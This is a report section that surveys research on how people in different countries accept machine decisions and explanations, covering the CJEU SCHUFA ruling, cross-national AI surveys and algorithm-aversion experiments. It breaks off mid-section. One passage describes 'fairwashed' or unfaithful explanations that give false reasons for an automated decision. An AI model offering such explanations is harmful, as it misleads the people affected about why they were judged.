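# Cross-cultural differences in what counts as an acceptable reason from a machine

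## Explanation, justification and deference: the notions involved

Automated systems help banks decide whom to lend to, doctors reach a diagnosis and employers sift applications, and chat assistants advise people on private matters such as family quarrels. People differ in whether they accept a machine's judgement, whether they want a reason for it, what kind of reason satisfies them and whether they want a human to check it. Some of these differences are between countries, and researchers have tried to work out how many of them are cultural. They have learned much more about whether people will let a machine decide than about which kinds of reason people accept from one. These questions matter to companies whose AI models serve users worldwide, because they must decide, before knowing who the user is, how the model should explain its answers and when it should defer to a person.

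*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerns a woman identified as OQ who applied for a loan. The lender refused after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. SCHUFA's scoring assumes that a person will behave much as others with comparable characteristics have behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described in broad terms how it calculates scores. It would not list the factors or their weights, which it called a trade secret, and it said that its clients made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint, and she then went to court.

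### Four things the applicant may want

Someone in OQ's position may want an explanation, a justification, a chance to reply, or a human who can change the result, and getting one does not guarantee the others.

An *explanation* is an account of how the machine came to its output. The one OQ received had little detail. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller one for an invented loan applicant with an income of 900 euros, a stable job and two recent defaults. The model estimates the probability that she will fail to repay, and the lender refuses anyone above a cut-off. A widely used method called SHAP splits that estimate into contributions from each input. It starts from the model's average output, 0.4, adds 0.2 for the low income and 0.3 for the defaults, and subtracts 0.1 for the stable job. The total is 0.8,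 which is above the cut-off, so the lender refuses her. A counterfactual explanation instead names a change that would have reversed the result, such as a monthly income of 1,200 euros and no defaults in the past year.

Which form of explanation helps the applicant depends on what she wants to do with it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which aims at a better decision next time, from contestability, which aims at overturning the decision already made. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write that an applicant who seeks recourse accepts the refusal as correct, while one who contests it maintains that she would have repaid. They also argue that the standard explanations give her weak grounds for a reversal. If an explanation reveals that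 asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances, this seemingly absurd result suggests that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near her case, but it does not establish that they are wrong in her case. She would have stronger grounds if she could show that her file contained a false entry (as OQ alleged), that the model left out an important fact, or that a second, equally well-supported model would have approved her.

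A *justification* is an account of why the output is right or fair, whatever process produced it. The sum that ends in 0.8 is not a justification, since an applicant can follow every step and still ask why the lender put the cut-off where it did. In Tajouri and colleagues' hypothetical case, the lender answers that the cut-off protects people from debts they cannot afford, that it reflects statistics and regulatory guidelines, and that applicants close to it can get a different product or a fresh assessment. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, likewise distinguishes a credit-scoring system's internal logic from outside reasons grounded in legal, procedural and social norms, and argues that consumers need the outside reasons to benefit from a right to explanation. Other writers use the terms differently. Huang and Grote reserve "justification" for the defence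 of using a model at all, on everyone, and Muralidharan and Savulescu use "justifiability" for an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct.

*Voice* is the chance to state one's case before anyone makes or confirms the decision. Here the information goes the other way, from the person to the decider. In one dialogue constructed by Tajouri and colleagues, the applicant says that a short illness caused her defaults and that she has since repaid all her debts on time. The decider would not learn of the illness from the income and default figures in her file.

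*Human review* is examination of an automated decision by a person with the power to change it. A call-centre clerk who listens but cannot change the result provides voice without review. In OQ's case, it was hard to tell who had that power. SCHUFA had the details of the score but said it made no decision, while the lender made the decision without having the details. The German court that referred the case to the CJEU worried that this split would leave applicants unprotected. The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision where lenders "draw strongly" on it, as the law firm Matheson explains in its note *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*.

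European law treats most of these notions as separate entitlements. Recital 71 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes, lists the rights to obtain an explanation, obtain human intervention, express one's point of view and challenge the decision. It does not mention justification, which Tajouri and colleagues regard as a gap.

Ordinary people also distinguish between these wants. Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020, *A cold, technical decision-maker*) held five workshops in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose among hypothetical systems that traded accuracy against explanation, appeal or oversight. One American called the explanation the foundation of any appeal. Another chose the most accurate system, which gave no explanation, reasoning that some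 explanations would be impossible to follow anyway and that people could still appeal and talk to somebody. The same person also described a general need to hear how a decision was made. So someone who wants explanations in general can still choose a system without them when it offers something else.

### Two senses of "acceptable reason"

A reason is acceptable in the descriptive sense if people do accept it, and in the normative sense if they would be right to accept it. Researchers can use a survey or an experiment to find out which reasons people accept, but no survey can settle which ones they would be right to accept. The loan case shows how far the two can differ.

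Suppose the lender tells OQ that her income is too low for the sum she wants. She finds this plausible and stops asking, but the reason she has accepted is false, because her address drove the score. Tajouri and colleagues describe a similar trick in hiring, where a company rejects everyone from outside one affluent neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy, but may be using addresses to keep out people from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. Bigdeli et al. (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, warn of "fairwashed" explanations, which make a system look fairer than it is.

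A *faithful explanation* reports what actually produced the output. EU law now requires something close to this. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. According to the CJEU press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", and handing over an algorithm is not enough. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that the duty extends to any discrepancy between the actual profiling and the result the agency gave the customer.

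Tajouri and colleagues point out that a justification can be good even if it appeals to a norm that played no part in the system's design. A lender, for example, can fairly defend its cut-off as a protection against over-indebtedness even if its engineers were thinking only of profit. But it deceives OQ if it tells her that protection was the motive.

A reason can also be sound without satisfying the people who hear it. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish a decision that the evidence warrants from one that matches what the person would have done. A lender that approves only applicants whose chance of repaying exceeds 90% will reject those it correctly rates at 85%, even though about 85 of every 100 such applicants would have repaid. The lender's reason is true and its caution may be defensible, but most of these applicants have a grievance. Participants in workshops run by Woodruff and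 colleagues saw this problem immediately. When considering a system that was right 95% of the time, several thought mainly about being in the other 5%, and one German participant compared it to playing poker.

France's national admissions platform, Parcoursup, matches school-leavers to university courses. Its designers defend it as fully lawful, but Tajouri and colleagues find that rejected applicants complain that a good student deserves the course of his or her choice more than they dispute the platform's legality. In a 2019 survey, 27% of students called the platform unfair. The grounds for a refusal often stay hidden, however, so some of the resentment may come from not being given reasons rather than from rejecting sound ones. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) notes that the decision maker and the person affected may disagree about what makes a useful justification. Any worldwide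 default therefore has to take a position on the philosophical question of whom a reason must satisfy.

### Who yields to whom

*Delegation* means letting a machine make a decision or fill a role, as when a lender lets a model decide on an application and no employee looks at the file. *Reliance* means following a machine's advice while keeping the decision, as when a loan officer reads the score and goes along with it. *Deference* means that the machine yields to the user's judgement or passes a question to a human, as when lending software sends borderline applications to an officer. Much of the literature instead uses "defer" for people yielding to machines. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, write of skilled workers' reluctance to defer to algorithms, which this report would call reluctance to rely on them.

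Delegation and reliance are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Tajouri and colleagues observe that most so-called decision systems only produce recommendations, which a human is free to ignore. Yet an officer who never departs from the score has in effect delegated the decision, and the SCHUFA ruling was based on roughly that kind of dependence.

*Algorithm aversion* is a preference for a human's judgement over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm does as well or better. *Algorithm appreciation* is a tendency to give more weight to advice when it supposedly comes from an algorithm. Sunstein and Gaffe note that "aversion" is also used more loosely, for cases in which nobody knows who is more accurate and even for cases in which the humans are. They regard aversion as an apparent mistake only when the algorithm does better, and even then they accept that a person might have a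 good reason to want a human judge. OQ might think the model more accurate than any loan officer and still want a person who will listen to her about the disputed entries.

### Decisions about a person and advice to a person

OQ did not ask SCHUFA to judge her, and she could not ignore its judgement. Suppose that after the refusal she asks a chat assistant whether to borrow the money from her brother, with whom she has quarrelled. The answer is advice, and she can disregard it, argue with it, or rephrase the question and ask again.

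All four things she wanted from the lender take a different form with the assistant. Voice takes little effort, because she can type an objection and get a revised answer. Human review has no obvious counterpart, since she already has the power to decide, but it remains open whether the assistant should defer to her view of her brother or send her to a debt adviser. The lender's justification had to show that the refusal was fair to her as one applicant among many, whereas the assistant's has to show that the advice is good for her, and perhaps that it is fair to her brother, who has no part in the conversation. The assistant's explanation comes in the same fluent prose as its advice, and she cannot tell from the prose whether the stated reasons are faithful.

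The law also treats advice to a user differently from a decision about a person. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Ordinary advice to a user is not such a decision. Some cases involve both advice and a decision. If a loan officer asks a chat assistant about OQ's file, the model advises the officer and the officer decides about OQ, so a reason that satisfies the officer may not satisfy OQ.

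Most of the evidence on what people accept from machines concerns decisions about people. The question of how a model should behave by *default*, when neither the user nor the deploying business has said what they want, mostly concerns advice to people. Findings about decisions are an uncertain guide to advice, since a person could consistently reject a machine's decision on their loan and welcome its opinion about their brother. Sunstein and Gaffe caution that the considerations behind algorithm aversion may not be the same for large language models, the kind of system behind chat assistants.

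### Culture, and country in its place

Culture in this research usually means the values, norms and habits that members of a group learn from one another and largely share. A profession, a faith or a region can have a culture, but researchers mostly compare countries, largely for practical reasons. Polling firms sample by country, respondents can easily say where they live, and scores for cultural values are published by country.

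The best-known scores go back to the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who analysed surveys of IBM employees in dozens of countries from around 1970. *Individualism and collectivism* describe how far people see themselves as independent of their group or as defined by their ties to it. Hofstede inferred a country's position from what employees wanted in a job, such as time for their personal lives. *Power distance* is how far people accept that authority is shared unequally. He measured it partly by asking how often employees were afraid to disagree with their managers.

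These scales suggest predictions about how people respond to explanations, but there is little evidence on whether people divide along these lines. An applicant from a country with high power distance might take the bank's word more readily. One from a collectivist country might prefer *externalist* explanations, which cite roles, rules, norms or circumstances ("our credit policy bars loans to anyone with debts above 45% of income"), to *internalist* ones, which cite an agent's inner states or parameters ("the model gave your two defaults great weight").

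A country's score is an average, so it is a poor guide to any one citizen's views. This is why the *country share of variance* matters. It is the proportion of the variation among individuals that lies between countries rather than within them. If that share were 10%, the other 90% would lie among people in the same country, and knowing an applicant's country would not help a lender much in guessing what reason she wants.

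Comparing countries also mixes the effects of culture with those of law, income, experience of AI and the quality of banks and courts. If a survey found that Germans were unusually keen on explanations, this might be because they have come to expect them under the GDPR. Woodruff and colleagues chose their four countries because regulators there were interested in AI and there were earlier studies to build on, and they warn against drawing cross-country conclusions from their workshops. Attitudes can conflict even within one type of institution in one country. Tajouri and colleagues describe some French universities with a long elitist tradition, where selection through Parcoursup was no break with the past, and others where people still believe that everyone with a baccalauréat has a right to enter, and where selection was adopted reluctantly.

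## Letting a machine decide: what people in different countries say

Researchers usually study delegation by naming a job and asking people how they would feel about AI doing it. Some ask how afraid people would be, others ask whether they would accept the machine, and a few make them choose between a machine and a human. Opinion pollsters mostly ask how people feel about AI in general, and have repeated the same questions for several years. The results are fairly consistent about which jobs people would hand over, but much less consistent about which countries are most willing to do it.

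### Which jobs people would hand over

For *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (2024), Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people, 500 in each country. The answers date from between 2021, the year in the study's ethics approval number, and 2024. A panel company recruited respondents to match each country's mix of ages and genders. Respondents watched a one-minute video that introduced AI through self-driving cars, Apple's assistant Siri and the software behind online advertisements and news feeds. Then they rated, from 0 to 100, how afraid they were of AI being a doctor, a judge, a manager, a care worker, a religious worker or a journalist.

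AI judges ranked first or second among the most feared uses of AI in all 20 countries, and AI journalists ranked last or second-last in 17. Few findings in research on delegation are as close to universal. *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace*, the Max Planck Society's press release on the study, suggests this is because people can decide for themselves what to make of a news story, while a court's ruling leaves them little choice. This is a guess, since the survey did not ask people why they were afraid, but it fits the distinction between advising a person and making a decision about her.

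In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) studied willingness instead of fear, using answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. Ithra, a cultural centre in Saudi Arabia, had collected the data online with a consultancy between 26 July and 29 August 2023. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements, each putting an AI in a different role. The table gives the share who agreed somewhat or strongly.

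| Role | What people agreed to | Average of 35 countries | Lowest to highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Using one for support in day-to-day tasks | 75.7% | 50.8% to 89.2% |
| Mental-health adviser | Using a service such as a chatbot to talk through a minor problem | 60.6% | 33.0% to 85.9% |
| Teacher | Letting one teach their child | 49.8% | 24.9% to 77.4% |
| Doctor | Letting one diagnose them | 45.3% | 25.6% to 71.3% |

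Yankouskaya and colleagues read this as a ranking in which willingness drops once a role requires formal expertise and mistakes have serious consequences. Some of the difference probably comes from the wording, since the two popular statements began with "I would use" and the two less popular ones with "I would let". Someone who uses a chatbot to talk through a minor worry can close the window at any point, but someone who lets an AI teach their child has handed the teaching over to it. The popular statements are therefore closer to reliance than to delegation.

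Many people would take a companion for day-to-day tasks to mean an assistant, and Yankouskaya and colleagues accept that the loose wording may have inflated the companion figure. Loneliness made almost no difference to the answers, which would be odd if people had been thinking of friendship. The figure therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of the world's internet users want an artificial friend.

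Most people prefer a human decider to a machine, at least when much is at stake. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, described ten decisions, most involving serious risks, to nationally representative samples in six countries. A strong majority preferred a human decider across all six countries. Sunstein and Reisch (2023), in *Do People Like Algorithms?*, had earlier found that the groups they tested split about equally when they knew nothing about either the human or the algorithm, though they called those findings highly preliminary. The earlier study also used a wide variety of settings, and the later study's focus on serious risks could by itself have moved people towards the human.

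None of this shows that people are mistaken. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Yankouskaya and colleagues told respondents how well AI performs in these jobs, and Kaiser and colleagues gave no information in the basic version of their questions. Some respondents may therefore have pictured a mediocre AI doctor and reasonably declined to see it.

### What makes people more or less willing

Dong and colleagues propose that people compare the traits a job needs with the traits they think AI could have, and fear AI more where it falls short. To test this, the researchers asked respondents how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good judge should be, and asked the same about the other five jobs. They also asked how far AI could show each trait "at its full potential". If a respondent thinks a good judge needs 85 points of determination out of 100 and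 that AI could reach 90, AI meets that requirement. The researchers counted the requirements AI met, which gave each person a score from 0 to 8 for each job.

Fear fell as the score rose, but for individuals the effect was tiny. Each extra match went with about one point less fear on the 100-point scale, and the score accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in people's answers. It accounted for 40% of the variation when the researchers compared average scores with average fear for each job in each country. Much of that came from differences between jobs, because the figure dropped to about 15% once the analysis gave each job its own typical level of fear. The researchers registered the prediction about individuals in advance but describe the analysis of averages as exploratory. The model could give a government some help in guessing which jobs will cause alarm, but hardly any in guessing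 how a particular citizen will react.

People who rated AI's potential highly were no less afraid of it than others, and the same was true of country averages. Fear depended instead on whether AI met the standard that a person set for the job. This suggests that a company will not calm people much by advertising how capable its system is if they worry that it lacks the warmth a care worker ought to have.

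People feared AI judges considerably more than the model predicted from the eight traits. Dong and colleagues conclude that something they did not measure drives much of the concern, but they do not say what. One possible explanation is that people care about features of a court that are not traits of the judge, such as the chance to state their case and to appeal.

China, Japan and Turkey did not fit the pattern either, because fear there did not fall as AI met more of the requirements. These three countries also had the least fear overall, so matching may matter only where people are already worried. Dong and colleagues mention this possibility but make little of the exceptions, since a test in 20 countries would turn up a few by chance.

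Kaiser and colleagues tried to change some respondents' minds by having them read a brief account of the human decider's expertise, the data behind the algorithm, or both. The account of the human's expertise raised the majority for humans by 3 percentage points, while the account of the algorithm's data lowered it by 11 points. Reading both lowered it by 8 points, the sum of the separate effects.

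The 11-point shift is the largest of these effects, and it took very little text to produce. Most people still preferred the human, however, and Kaiser and colleagues call the effect of such information relatively modest. The text also described the data the algorithm relied on in general, not how it had reached a particular output, which made it closer to a credential than an explanation. We can therefore infer little from this result about how people would respond if a machine gave reasons for its decision in their own case.

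Experience seemed to matter more. Among people who had had good experiences with algorithms, the preference for humans reversed once they read about the algorithm's data. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers could randomly assign information but not past experience. People who already like algorithms probably use them more and remember the results more favorably.

In the survey of 35 countries, the best predictor of willingness was trust in online information. Yankouskaya and colleagues estimate that about 30% of people with fairly low trust would let an AI doctor diagnose them, compared with about 55% of those with fairly high trust. (They describe the trust question inconsistently, so it is unclear which end of the scale meant trust, and this finding depends on their having coded it correctly.) Women were less willing than men in all four roles. The gap was widest for the doctor,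 with an estimated 35% of women and 49% of men willing, and it was about the same at all levels of trust, optimism and anxiety.

### How far countries differ

Average fear in Dong and colleagues' survey was above 64 points in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. These gaps are much larger than sampling error would produce. Countries differed even more in willingness (see the ranges in the table above). In the most willing country, 71% would let an AI doctor diagnose them, while in the least willing country only 51% would even use an AI companion for everyday tasks. The roles rank in a fairly similar order across countries, but a person's country can matter as much as the role.

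People in Egypt were among the most willing in the 35-country survey, and people in France among the least. To check whether differences in trust or cheerfulness explained this, Yankouskaya and colleagues estimated how willing people in each country would be if all countries had the same levels of trust in online information, optimism, life satisfaction, loneliness and anxiety. They also held gender constant. The highest and lowest countries still differed by nearly 30 percentage points.

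That remainder includes everything about a country that the survey did not measure, so it is not necessarily culture. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI doctor or teacher because human ones are scarce, or may prefer to discuss their mental health with a machine where telling a person carries a stigma. They also suggest that governments in China, India and the Gulf states have promoted AI as a route to national development, and that citizens may have adopted this view. These explanations are all plausible, but the study tested none of them because it had no data about the countries themselves.

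One of their explanations is more clearly cultural. Social scientists call a culture tight if it has strong norms and punishes people who break them, and loose if it tolerates more deviation. Yankouskaya and colleagues propose that people in tight cultures find it natural for a machine to decide by rule, whereas people in loose cultures put more weight on individual judgement. They note that Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China, which researchers often describe as tight, ranked near the top, and looser France, Sweden and Britain near the bottom.

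Dong and colleagues tested an index of cultural looseness against fear and found no significant correlation for any of the six jobs. The same was true of Hofstede's scores, including individualism and power distance, and of national wealth, religiosity, the rule of law and how far a country had developed AI. This is the most direct test of Hofstede's dimensions in these surveys, and it did not support them. But with only 20 countries, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 to reach the usual threshold for significance, so the test could easily have missed weaker links. It also covered only fear, and culture might still affect willingness.

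*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The main question was whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, by telephone, face to face or, in Australia, mainly through an online panel. It put the main question to 5,023 Americans that June. The share who were mainly concerned ranged from 50% in the United States and Italy to 16% in South Korea. No more than three in ten people in any country were mainly excited.

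Pew also asked whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India, 89% did and only 19% were mainly concerned about AI. In Greece, 22% did and 47% were mainly concerned. Across all 25 countries, Pew's percentages give a substantial correlation of about −0.5 between trust and concern. Australia is an exception, since 65% trust their country to regulate AI but 49% are mainly concerned, nearly as many as in the US. Trust in regulators may reduce concern, but people who like AI may also be more relaxed about whoever regulates it. Still, the correlation suggests that national attitudes to AI partly reflect attitudes to the authorities that regulate it.

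People are poor judges of how their compatriots feel. Dong and colleagues asked respondents to estimate how afraid most others in their country were. In every country, more than half guessed too high, from 51% in China to 64% in Nigeria, and respondents' guesses followed their own level of fear quite closely. Offering some respondents in South Korea and the United Kingdom a reward for accuracy did not improve their guesses. So if a company asks its local staff how the public would react to an AI doctor, their answers will largely reflect how they would react themselves.

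### Why the rankings of countries disagree

The countries with the most fear of AI are not also the least willing and the most concerned, so these surveys do not all measure one national attitude towards AI. The table compares seven countries. For Poushter and colleagues' question, the median across all 25 countries was 34%.

| Country | Fear of AI in six jobs (Dong and colleagues) | Willingness to give AI four roles (Yankouskaya and colleagues) | More concerned than excited (Poushter and colleagues) |
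|---|---|---|---|
| India | Among the three highest | High | 19% |
| Saudi Arabia | Among the three highest | High | Not surveyed |
| China | Among the three lowest | High | Not surveyed |
| South Korea | In between | Middling | 16% |
| Brazil | In between | Middling | 48% |
| France | In between | Low | 35% |
| United Kingdom | In between | Low | 39% |

India and Saudi Arabia are the most surprising, since people there reported both great fear of AI and great willingness to use it. Fear is about what might happen, so someone who expects AI to take over a job soon may fear it and still plan to use it, especially if the alternative is no doctor at all. The studies also asked about different jobs. Dong and colleagues asked about judges and managers, who have power over people, while Yankouskaya and colleagues included a companion that helps with chores.

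Another explanation is that people in some countries tend to pick high numbers on questionnaires or to agree with whatever a statement says. All four of Yankouskaya and colleagues' statements favoured AI, so a habit of agreeing would have raised a country's willingness scores in every role. In Dong and colleagues' survey, a habit of picking high numbers would have raised its fear scores. A country with both habits would look both fearful and willing. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that other researchers can convert their scores into rankings of jobs, which these habits affect less. This is a good reason to put more faith in the finding that people fear AI judges most than in the finding that Indians are more afraid than Japanese people.

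India's low level of concern in the Pew survey is partly due to who took part. Pew interviewed a national sample face to face, and 35% of the Indians in it had heard nothing about AI, while 26% gave no answer to the question about concern and excitement. Dong and colleagues' respondents belonged to a commercial survey panel, had just watched a video about AI and had passed a short test on it. A company whose customers are all online would learn more from the panel, but a government planning to automate welfare payments would learn more from Pew's sample.

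South Korea's position depends on how one reads the 61% who were equally concerned and excited about AI, the highest share of any country surveyed. Only 16% were mainly concerned, the lowest share. Few South Koreans are simply at ease with AI, which may help explain why they were only moderately willing to give it the four roles.

Question format similarly affects the results for Indonesia. The polling company Ipsos asks separately whether AI products and services make people excited and whether they make them nervous, so people can say yes to both. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that an average of 52% of people across 30 countries were excited in 2025 and 53% were nervous, and it lists Indonesia among the most excited countries. Pew asked people to weigh the two feelings against each other, and only 14% of Indonesians were mainly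 excited, slightly below the median. Ipsos also polls largely online, while Pew interviewed Indonesians face to face and found that 43% had never heard of AI.

Optimism about AI often seems to be optimism about the economy. Ipsos found that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where people most expected it to help the economy. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* describes Ipsos polling in which Japanese people are pessimistic about AI by Asian standards. It suggests that a bleak economic outlook may be part of the reason, because the pessimism extends to what AI will do for jobs and productivity. Yet Japanese people were among the least afraid of AI in the six jobs that Dong and colleagues studied. The two findings are compatible, since a person can expect little from AI without fearing it.

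The two surveys gave similar results for at least one country, the United States, which had one of the highest levels of fear in Dong and colleagues' survey and, with Italy, the highest level of concern in Pew's. Many of the systems people use in other countries come from American companies, although the American public is unusually wary of such systems.

### Whether answers have changed as use has spread

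Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question about their concern and excitement about AI every year since 2021. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives the results. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults for the latest round, between 22 and 28 June 2026. The best yearly series for other countries comes from Ipsos, and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI's *AI Index Report 2026* reproduces it up to 2025. The Ipsos figures are averages, and the set of countries changes slightly from year to year.

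| Year | Americans more concerned than excited (Pew) | AI products make me nervous (Ipsos average) | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | | |
| 2022 | 38% | 39% | 52% |
| 2023 | 52% | 52% | 54% |
| 2024 | 51% | 50% | 55% |
| 2025 | 50% | 52% | 59% |
| 2026 | 52% | | |

Worry rose between 2022 and 2023 in both series, by 14 points among Americans and by 13 points in the Ipsos average. The obvious explanation is the publicity that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, though it can't be proved from either series. Worry has barely moved since then. Pew found that the share of American adults who had used ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, to 34%, while the share who were mainly concerned went from 52% to 50%. The share who were mainly excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

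This seems to conflict with the finding that people with good experiences of algorithms are more likely to prefer them. If good experiences won people over, we would expect concern to fall as more people tried the technology. Perhaps their experiences have been mixed, or perhaps people who find a chatbot useful for their own emails still worry about what AI will do to everyone else. The Ipsos figures support the idea that appreciation and worry can grow together. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 4 points, and the share who felt nervous rose by 2.

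Regions also differ in ways the averages do not show. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), Southeast Asian countries remain among the most optimistic about AI. More than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and Malaysia had the largest increase since 2024. In these countries, expecting profound change seems to go together with approval, although the two are not the same.

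Older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned in 18 of the 25 countries Poushter and colleagues surveyed. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 or over. Attitudes might soften as younger generations replace older ones, but today's young people may also become warier as they age. A single survey cannot separate the effect of being young from the effect of having grown up with the technology.

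These trends all concern AI in general. The figures on particular jobs were each measured only once, and the larger set dates from the summer of 2023, when chatbots were far less capable than now and far fewer people had asked one about a medical symptom. The share of people who would let an AI doctor diagnose them could have changed a lot since then, even if people still say AI makes them just as nervous.

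## Following a machine's advice

People who follow a machine's advice still make the decision themselves, which makes reliance easier to study than delegation. Researchers can give people a question, show them some advice and see how they use it, whereas surveys of delegation only record what people say they would accept. Research on reliance grew quickly after two sets of American experiments that seem to contradict each other. People in one set rejected an algorithm that outperformed them, while people in the other gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

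### Abandoning an algorithm after a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on when people give up on an algorithm. In the first, 361 people at a University of Pennsylvania laboratory played a business school admissions officer. They read details from real applications, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well each student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Some people first went through 15 practice cases that showed them how accurate the model was, how accurate they were, or both. Others had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to stake a bonus of up to $10 on the model's next ten forecasts or on their own.

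The model was not very accurate, missing a student's true position by about 22 percentiles on average, but participants did worse, missing by about 27. People who had seen the model's forecasts during practice were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model outperform the human, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

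The same thing happened when participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task on which humans made nearly twice as much error as the model. It also happened when people chose between the model and another participant, so pride in their own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

People seem to hold mistakes against a machine more than against a person. In the first experiment, people with no practice rated their confidence in the model at about 3.0 on a five-point scale, while those who had watched only the model rated it at 2.5. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Inflated expectations may partly explain this. Before seeing any forecasts, participants in the largest experiment thought the model would place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it could place only 6. They also expected 17 from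 a human, who could place about 2, so disappointment alone doesn't explain why they forgave only the human. Participants also thought humans were better at learning from mistakes, which would make only the machine's errors look permanent.

Sunstein and Gaffe list asymmetrical forgiveness, the tendency to forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's, as one of several causes of algorithm aversion. Others include a wish to stay in control and a belief that human experts know things an algorithm does not.

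Another possible cause is *uniqueness neglect*, people's belief that an algorithm ignores what is special about them. Dietvorst and colleagues did not study this directly, but their participants rated humans as better than the model at treating each student individually and at spotting exceptions. Participants saw no such advantage when the task was to rank states. This worry might be strongest in individualist countries, but these experiments can't show whether it is, because they compared no countries and the participants were judging other people's prospects rather than being judged themselves.

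### Giving an algorithm's advice more weight

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, did not ask people to choose between themselves and a machine. They measured how far people moved towards a piece of advice. Each participant made an estimate, saw the advice and then made a final estimate. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance that the person moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

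A weight of advice of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and the advice was 163 pounds. Suppose a participant first guesses 143 pounds and then changes her answer to 152. She has moved 9 of the 20 pounds between her first guess and the advice, so her weight of advice is 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45. If she had stopped at 149, it would have been 6 ÷ 20 = 0.30.

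Those two figures match the averages that Logg and colleagues found. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, and people who thought it came from other participants gave it 0.30. The advice was the same, so only the label can explain the difference. The results were similar when people forecast the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for people) and even when they guessed how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academics, many of whom study decision-making, to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they predicted that the advice would get more weight when it was said to come from people.

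Both groups in the photograph experiment would have guessed more accurately if they had followed the advice more closely. The man weighed 164 pounds, so the participant who moved to 152 was still 12 pounds out, while the advice was only one pound out. If an adviser is just another randomly chosen person, the best policy is usually to move about halfway towards their estimate, because two people's errors partly cancel out. The advice here was the average of 415 earlier guesses, which justified moving further. Logg and colleagues report that people typically move only 30–35% of the way towards advice from others, so someone who largely ignores a machine may treat human advisers no better.

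The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues gave people no chance to see the algorithm fail. They also point out that in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people with no experience of either forecaster chose the model more often than the human. People in those experiments began with a fairly good opinion of the algorithm and lowered it when they saw mistakes. The experiments therefore do not prove a general distrust of algorithms, although other researchers have often cited them as proof of it.

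People may be more forgiving of chatbots. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* describes interviews in India and the United States in which people who got a wrong answer from a chatbot gently told it off and asked it to try again. They did not show this patience with fixed text from news outlets. If people turn away from algorithms partly because they think algorithms can't learn, a chatbot that corrects itself on request removes that reason, or appears to. Interviews can't establish this, but they suggest caution about applying the 2015 results to chat assistants. Interviewees showed the same forgiving attitude in both countries, which researchers often contrast.

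### Reliance in different countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested reliance on a much larger scale, surveying 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Respondents had to identify aircraft, a task that fairly junior military staff perform, with the help of a human or an AI adviser. The researchers wanted to know when people show automation bias, which is relying on a machine more than its reliability justifies.

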